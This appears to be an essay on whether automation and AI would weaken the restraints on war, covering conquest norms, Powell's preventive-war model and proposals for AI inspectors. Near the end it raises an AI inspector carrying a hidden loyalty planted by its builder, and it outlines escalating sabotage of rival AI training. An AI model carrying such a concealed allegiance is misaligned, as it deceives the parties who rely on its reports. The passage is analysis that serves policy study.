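Most countries have no nuclear weapons and rely partly on the rule that others may not take their land. Governments wrote versions of this rule into the League of Nations Covenant in 1919, the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, which renounced war as an instrument of policy, and Article 2(4) of the UN Charter in 1945. Mark Zacher found that about 80 percent of territorial wars before 1945 ended with land changing hands, compared with about 30 percent afterward. Almendron's *Putin is breaking 70 years of norms by invading Ukraine* describes Tanisha Fazal's finding that states almost stopped being destroyed by force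 after 1945. Her *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) credits the rule with this drop.

Altman (2020) disputes this explanation in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*. Using new data, he found that attempts to take whole countries became rare, while attempts to take small pieces of territory remained far more common than earlier studies had recognized. Before 1945, governments often started a war and then occupied a large territory. Since then, they have more often seized a small area, preferably one with few inhabitants and no garrison, and tried to avoid a war over it, a tactic strategists call a fait accompli. If the norm were the main restraint, small seizures should have declined as well. Altman concludes that governments have been avoiding war more than respecting borders.

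Dan Altman's 2026 book, *Taking Territory*, covers 175 attempts to seize territory from 1918 to 2024 and describes how miscalculated seizures led to many of the wars since 1945, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). For example, Argentina took the Falkland Islands in 1982 with almost no bloodshed, expecting Britain to accept it, but about 900 people died in the war that followed.

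Robots could make such seizures easier, because a government could land machines on an empty island without risking anyone. They could also make seizures harder, because the owner could afford to guard every island, though losing a robot garrison would provoke less anger than losing soldiers.

Automation might remove one motive for these seizures. *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (Altman and Lee 2022) found that the material or ethnic value of the land does little to explain them, and traced many to officers who want to advance their careers by being seen to take territory. An automated army would have few such officers. The finding is also some evidence against the fear that higher resource rents would bring conquest back. That evidence is weak because it comes from a period when taking resources was seldom profitable.

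### The norm after Ukraine

In its full-scale invasion in 2022, Russia tried to take all of Ukraine, and its troops hold about a fifth of the country. Fazal (2025), in *Conquests Are Back*, writes that the norm against conquest is crumbling. She judges the norm's strength by how other governments respond to violations (full essay reprinted in Vandenbroeck's *Ukraine Today*). The widespread outrage of 2022 faded, and many countries kept normal relations with Moscow. She thinks that small seizures may do more damage than large ones because they provoke weaker responses, as Russia's seizure of Crimea did in 2014.

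Governments that break the norm still make excuses, which Fazal takes as evidence that it retains some force. Vladimir Putin claimed that Ukraine was not a real state, and Rwanda denies taking part in the fighting in eastern Congo. In *Might Unmakes Right*, Hathaway and Shapiro (2025) are especially concerned about Donald Trump's threats to take territory by force, since the United States had long been the norm's most powerful supporter.

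The terms of a peace in Ukraine will matter a great deal to the norm against conquest. In September 2026 Russia's ambassador to the UN tied a settlement to Ukraine's recognition of the territory Russia has seized, the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal (2026) reported. In late November Volodymyr Zelensky offered to stop the fighting at the current front line but refused legal recognition, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026). Legal recognition can have practical effects. The United States never recognized the 1940 Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and when the Soviet Union fell apart, the three countries recovered their independence as existing states. Fried (2026), in *Chasing Yalta*, fears that American talks with Moscow are leading toward spheres of influence, in which large powers would accept each other's control over smaller neighbors.

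Such an arrangement has a precedent. *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich 2025) shows that European empires took no territory from one another's colonies between 1815 and 1914, while they conquered much of Africa and Asia. When British and French expeditions met at Fashoda in Sudan in 1898, their governments avoided a war. Goettlich thinks governments are more likely to change how they apply the norm against conquest than to abandon it. In an automated world, states with strong machine armies might respect each other's borders and take what they wanted from everyone else.

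### If conquest began to pay

Strong states may uphold the norm because they give up little by doing so. *The Return of Conquest?* points out that the United States had finished its own territorial expansion by the time Woodrow Wilson championed territorial integrity. If conquest has also been a bad investment for rich countries, as Coe and Markowitz calculate, then those countries would not want it even without the norm.

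Suppose a strong state gains $50 billion a year from secure borders worldwide and would lose $20 billion a year by conquering a neighbor. Both give it a reason to support the norm against conquest. If automation turned that loss into a profit of $80 billion, conquest would leave the state $30 billion a year ahead even if the norm collapsed as a result. If the state expected the norm to survive one exception, it would expect to gain the full $80 billion. Automation could thus weaken a norm that has nothing to do with labor, by changing the interests of the states that enforce it.

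The opposing view is that governments have reasons to keep the norm that do not depend on the profits of conquest. One is fear of general disorder. African governments agreed in 1964 to keep the borders they had inherited from colonial rule, although many of them divided peoples and some of the land was valuable. Nearly every government had a border a neighbor could challenge. *Territorial conflicts on the world stage* lists the self-interest of these leaders among the rival explanations for the norm's strength, alongside the influence of liberal democracies and of the two superpowers.

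Law, habit and attachment to territory also discourage conquest, and none of them depends on people having jobs. About 80 percent of pairs of neighboring states have either never had a territorial dispute or settled their last one at least twenty years ago, and disputes rarely reopen after that long. People also identify with their country's territory, which makes them willing to resist and makes foreign governments reluctant to hand it over.

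These reasons protect some countries better than others. Fear of disorder restrains a government that could itself become a victim, so it would weaken if nobody could defeat that government's machines. Identity offers less protection if a conqueror can easily control or expel a population. Courts and treaties deter aggression only if other states are willing to impose sanctions or send weapons. The indirect danger is therefore greatest for small, resource-rich countries whose protectors would also profit from taking them.

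If fear of war explains most of the restraint that others credit to the norm, as Altman's findings suggest, losing the norm would matter less. But automation would also make many wars cheaper, which would directly weaken that fear.

### Alliances and American power

Alliances and the military predominance of the United States are a third possible cause of peace. No state has tried to conquer a NATO member's territory in Europe, while Russia has invaded Georgia and Ukraine, neither of which was a member. The political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds found that states whose allies had promised to defend them were less likely to become targets of militarized disputes. However, governments may avoid promising to defend the countries most likely to need it.

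Alliances do not depend on workers, but a country still needs a reason to run risks for an ally. Automation would make an ally's soldiers and taxpayers less valuable to the United States, while its location, minerals and chip factories could become more valuable. If the United States defends allies for those assets, its promise might be firm for Taiwan but weak for a small country that has none of them. American predominance depends even less than alliances do on a large population, and automation could preserve or end it depending on who automates first.

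## When one country automates before another

Countries will automate at different times. The first to do so could build a robot army while its rivals still had to recruit soldiers and answer to the soldiers' families, and its economy might pull away from theirs within a few years. Its restraints on war would weaken early, while its rivals would keep theirs but gain a new reason to fight, because if they waited, they would face a much stronger opponent.

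A preventive war is one that a government starts because it expects to be weaker later. It results from a commitment problem. As Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both sides know that the rising state's promises would be worthless once it was strong.

### When waiting is worse than fighting

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell worked out how large a shift in power must be to cause war. In his model, two states divide a prize that yields benefits every year, such as the income from a territory. Either can fight for all of it, but war permanently destroys a fraction d of its value. Both sides know the odds of winning, so misjudging them cannot cause war.

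Suppose the declining state has a 60 percent chance of winning a war today and a 40 percent chance next year, and war would destroy 10 percent of the prize. If it fights now, it gets 0.6 × 0.9 = 54 percent of the prize a year on average. If it waits, the rising state could get 54 percent by fighting, and will leave the declining state no more than 46 percent. Even if the rising state offers the entire prize this year to keep the peace, the declining state would gain 46 points this year compared with fighting and lose at least 8 points in every later year, so it would be worse off overall after six more years.

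If war destroyed 30 percent of the prize, the declining state would get 42 percent by fighting now and up to 58 percent by waiting, so it would keep the peace.

For the general case, let p be the rising state's chance of winning today and Δ the amount by which that chance will grow. A government that cares about the distant future as much as the present can ignore a single year's payment, so it prefers to fight now when

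(1 − p)(1 − d) > 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d)

The left side is its share from fighting today, and the right side is the most it can keep after the shift. The inequality simplifies to

Δ(1 − d) > d

The term p drops out, so the temptation to fight depends on how fast the odds are changing, not on who is ahead now. If the odds shift by 0.20 and war destroys 30% of the prize, the left side is 0.14 and the two sides stay at peace. If war destroys only 10%, the left side is 0.18 and they fight.

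| Share of the prize that war destroys | Shift in the odds above which war follows |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.43 |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 5% | 0.05 |
| 1% | 0.01 |

Patience makes war more likely here, although it usually helps people cooperate. In the first example, the declining state would accept peace if it valued next year's benefits at less than about 85 percent of this year's. Less patient governments also cope better with slow shifts. If the same 0.20 shift came in equal steps over ten years, and both governments valued each year 5 percent less than the one before, they could reach a peaceful bargain, because the rising state would have ten years to make concessions.

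### How automation changes the calculation

Automation could make the shift larger and faster. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 the science would have advanced by a century, reaching a level otherwise expected fifty years after the planned retirement of America's next missile submarines. The last of those submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol in 2040.

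Automation could also reduce the losses from war, by replacing soldiers and speeding up reconstruction. Suppose a war between two rivals would destroy 30 percent of the prize, and one rival expects its chance of winning to fall by 0.10. If automation either doubled that fall to 0.20 or halved the destruction to 15 percent, they would stay at peace. If it did both, they would fight, because the declining rival would expect to lose 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.17 of the prize by waiting, which is more than the 0.15 that war would destroy.

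Powell assumes that war is equally destructive before and after the shift in power. Uneven automation would break that assumption, because a war today would kill soldiers on both sides, while a war after one side had automated might do that side little harm. If war between the rivals in the first example destroyed 30 percent of the prize now but only 10 percent later, the smallest shift that leads to war would fall from 0.43 to about 0.24. The prospect of less destructive wars later can therefore make a country attack now, even though fighting now destroys more.

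Nuclear weapons limit the danger. The probability of winning cannot shift by more than 1, so if war would destroy at least half the prize both now and later, no shift can satisfy the condition. Two countries that can both retaliate after a first strike are therefore fairly safe from this problem. They are less safe if one side's lead threatens to take away the other's ability to retaliate, because the leader would then lose little in a later war.

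The same arithmetic applies to two related problems. The first is an advantage from attacking first. If a state has a 60 percent chance of winning when it attacks first and a 40 percent chance when it is attacked, the 20-point difference works like a shift in power, because a government that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike. Automated armies that could disable each other's networks within minutes might create such an advantage. The second is a concession that is itself a source of power. Powell's examples include Czechoslovakia in 1938, and an equivalent in an automated economy might be a chip factory. A state that gave up such a factory to keep the peace would be weaker when its rival made the next demand.

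A government may also tire of paying to keep up with a rival. In 1953 Dwight Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that if the United States had to stay ready to outmatch a Soviet attack forever, the cost might "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. He did not start that war, but the burden would be heavier for a country that still paid soldiers while its rival mass-produced robots.

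The main doubt is whether power shifts this fast. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call such large, rapid economic shifts exceedingly rare. Armies are also slow to change. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mostly on how well the armed forces absorb it. Growth as fast as Forethought imagines would make large economic shifts much more common, but a country would still have to turn its new wealth into weapons, and its army would have to learn to use them.

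### Why weaker countries attacked in 1941

Powell's model predicts that a rising state will wait, since it will be stronger later. Yet in December 1941 Japan attacked the United States, and four days later Germany declared war on it too. Both had much smaller economies than America but had been catching up. Germany's economy grew from 31 percent of the size of America's in 1929 to 43 percent in 1938, and Japan's grew from 15 percent in 1929 to 23 percent in 1940.

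Monteiro and Debs explain this with a model in which the amount at stake depends on how much the weaker state invests. A dominant state can cut off the weaker state's raw materials or markets, has a reason to if it fears the weaker state's growth, and cannot credibly promise not to. The weaker state expects to lose much of what it produces, so it invests too little, which makes peace itself wasteful.

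Suppose a country could earn $100 billion a year if it invested freely, but earns only $60 billion because it fears an embargo. This wastes $40 billion a year. If a war would cost the two sides together less than that, and both care enough about the future, no bargain will keep the peace. Being weaker makes this worse, because a weak country cannot get better terms by threatening to fight.

Japan fits this account fairly well. The United States embargoed oil to Japan in July 1941, after Japanese forces advanced toward the resources of Southeast Asia. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union a month earlier, and Washington acted partly because it feared that Germany and Japan would together dominate Europe and Asia. Japan's leaders had to choose between economic decline and war against a much stronger country.

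Germany fits less well. Hitler complained about American economic pressure, and in a book he wrote in 1928 he called the United States the great rival Germany would have to match. But he also wanted to conquer Eastern Europe whatever the United States did. In April 1939 Franklin Roosevelt offered to discuss freer trade and arms control if Hitler promised not to attack a list of more than thirty countries. American restrictions on Japan were also a reaction to conquest, not simply a strong country's attempt to hold down a growing one. Monteiro and Debs themselves say economic motives were only part of the cause. Two cases chosen to illustrate a theory also cannot show how often such restrictions lead to war.

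A country that leads in automation can create danger by trying to protect its lead. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Monteiro and Debs had expected economic ties to help keep the peace between the two countries as long as cutting China off remained expensive for the United States, and the chip restrictions suggest that it is now willing to bear some of that expense. In their theory, though, a country that can supply itself is harder to constrain. They argue that the United States and the Soviet Union had little economic reason to fight because each had its own markets and resources. Robots that made China self-sufficient would therefore remove one motive for war, but they would also weaken the restraint that comes from trade.

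### Striking a rival's AI program

A government that feared a rival's lead in AI might attack the rival's AI program instead of starting a full war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect this to happen if one country tries to get far ahead of the others. They are mainly concerned with superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If AI systems did all AI research, even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into a year. A country could use superintelligence to dominate its rivals, or lose control of it and endanger everyone.

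Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that the expectation of sabotage would discourage anyone from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Rivals would escalate from spying to secretly spoiling the training of AI models, then to open cyberattacks on data centers and power plants, and finally to missile strikes. Burying a data center to protect it would take years and cost far more, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

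In the terms of Powell's model, sabotage lets a government stop the shift in power with little loss to itself. A government that would never risk a war to prevent a shift of 0.10 might well approve a cyberattack. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the precedent of Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009. It caused no war at the time, but it only delayed Iran's nuclear program, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

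Iran had no nuclear weapons, while the two leading AI powers, China and the United States, have them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's ostensibly harmless research. But they think either might take the risk if it saw the other's AI improving explosively, and that tension over Taiwan's chip factories makes a crisis more likely.

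Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives rough odds for each step of the argument, assuming the United States leads. It puts the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power at about 70 percent. If China did expect this, the paper gives a 60 percent chance that it would delay the American program by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These odds are one analyst's judgments, but they show how an argument can seem plausible at every step and still probably be wrong.

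Sabotage may also become less useful over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that sabotage would slow AI development without stopping it permanently. If companies made their systems very hard to hack, missiles would be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable.

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study, judges the probability of war low in absolute terms. It finds that a country is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on artificial general intelligence than to stop a rival from gaining one. This fits Powell's model, because a country with a monopoly expects its lead to shrink and is therefore the one in decline. The United States was in that position from 1945 to 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed threatening or attacking the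 Soviet Union before it could catch up. The United States did not attack, partly because it had few bombs and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. A country with a monopoly on robot armies might face fewer obstacles.

### Whether a government would see the shift coming

Rendall and colleagues think preventive war is less likely because many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a government will not fight to prevent a shift it does not expect. There may also be no obvious moment to act. Delaney points out that a country can add computing power a little at a time and never cross a clear line. But he also argues that vague threats can still deter, as NATO deters Russian flights into its airspace without saying exactly which ones it will shoot down.

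Uncertainty is not reliably safe, however. Satellites can count missile silos and data centers, but they cannot show how capable an AI model is. Two governments could both believe they were ahead, which can rule out a deal, or both believe they were falling behind. The United States has the strongest AI models and China installs far more industrial robots, so each government has a reason to fear the other's advantage.

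*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises about the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Participants who thought it would give a lasting advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, so beliefs about the technology may matter as much as the technology. Contributors to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) disagree about whether the greater danger lies in the ambiguous period before such AI exists or in the race to build it. One contributor is James Fearon, who proposed the bargaining model. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that simple countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence.

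If he is right, the best response to a rival's lead is to make that lead matter less. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make itself more resilient instead of trying to win the race or slow its rivals down. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a reply to Hendrycks and colleagues, similarly recommends restraint and reassurance over threats of attack. In Powell's formula, resilience reduces Δ, because a country that could hide its missiles and keep its power grid running would lose less by waiting, even if its rival became much richer.

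### Whether growth would leave enough to share

Fast growth could also make waiting more attractive, because a smaller share of a much larger economy can be worth more. Suppose the prize yields $100 billion a year now and would yield $1 trillion a year after ten years of peace. A war would destroy the laboratories and factories behind this growth and leave the yield near $100 billion. Fighting would give the declining state about $54 billion a year, while ten years of peace would give it $100 billion a year even if its share fell to a tenth.

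The prospect of growth discourages war only if war would stop the growth. If the winner could take over the factories intact, tenfold growth would raise the value of fighting and waiting equally, so it would not affect the choice. Growth also cannot reassure a government that fears conquest more than poverty. A promise to share the wealth does not solve the original problem, because it depends on the leading country's willingness to keep it.

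### AI as negotiator and inspector

The declining state in the first example fights even though both sides would prefer some deals available today to war. By fighting now, it can get 54 percent of the prize and the rising state 36 percent, so a permanent deal that gives the declining state between 54 and 64 percent would suit them both. The deal fails because the rising state could get 54 percent by fighting next year, so if it had agreed to take 46, it would want to renegotiate. A penalty worth at least 8 percent of the prize a year would be enough to make it keep its word.

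Courts and police impose such penalties within a country, but no world government can impose them on a great power. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might let countries make binding commitments and help them monitor arms control agreements. For example, an automated army could run software that prevents it from crossing an agreed border, and both countries could check the code. AI systems could also search through far more possible bargains than diplomats can and combine concessions on trade, territory and weapons.

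Inspection is the more immediate use. Governments resist letting foreign experts into laboratories because the experts could steal what they see. Hendrycks and colleagues propose AI inspectors that would examine a project's code on site and report only whether it followed the rules. The inspector could be erased afterward so that it kept no record of what it saw.

But both governments would first have to trust the AI inspector. Examining an AI model's internal workings does not yet reliably show how it will behave, and whoever built it might have hidden a loyalty in it. Two rivals could train the inspector together, though each would then worry about sabotage by the other. They could still make a deal without perfect proof that the inspector is trustworthy. In the example, the declining state gains up to 10 points from a deal compared with war, so it could accept some risk of being cheated.

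Enforcement is harder because a country strong enough to break the agreement might also be strong enough to replace the software that enforces it. Rivals could reduce this risk by splitting control of the chips or the weapons, so that neither could quickly rearm alone. A lasting agreement could also lock in the interests of whoever governed when it was signed, at the expense of weaker countries.

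The rising state has the most reason to accept binding limits while its rival can still threaten war, and much less once it has pulled ahead. A machine that both sides trusted would help only if it were ready before that happened, and the AI progress that would make such a machine possible could also let the rising state pull ahead sooner.
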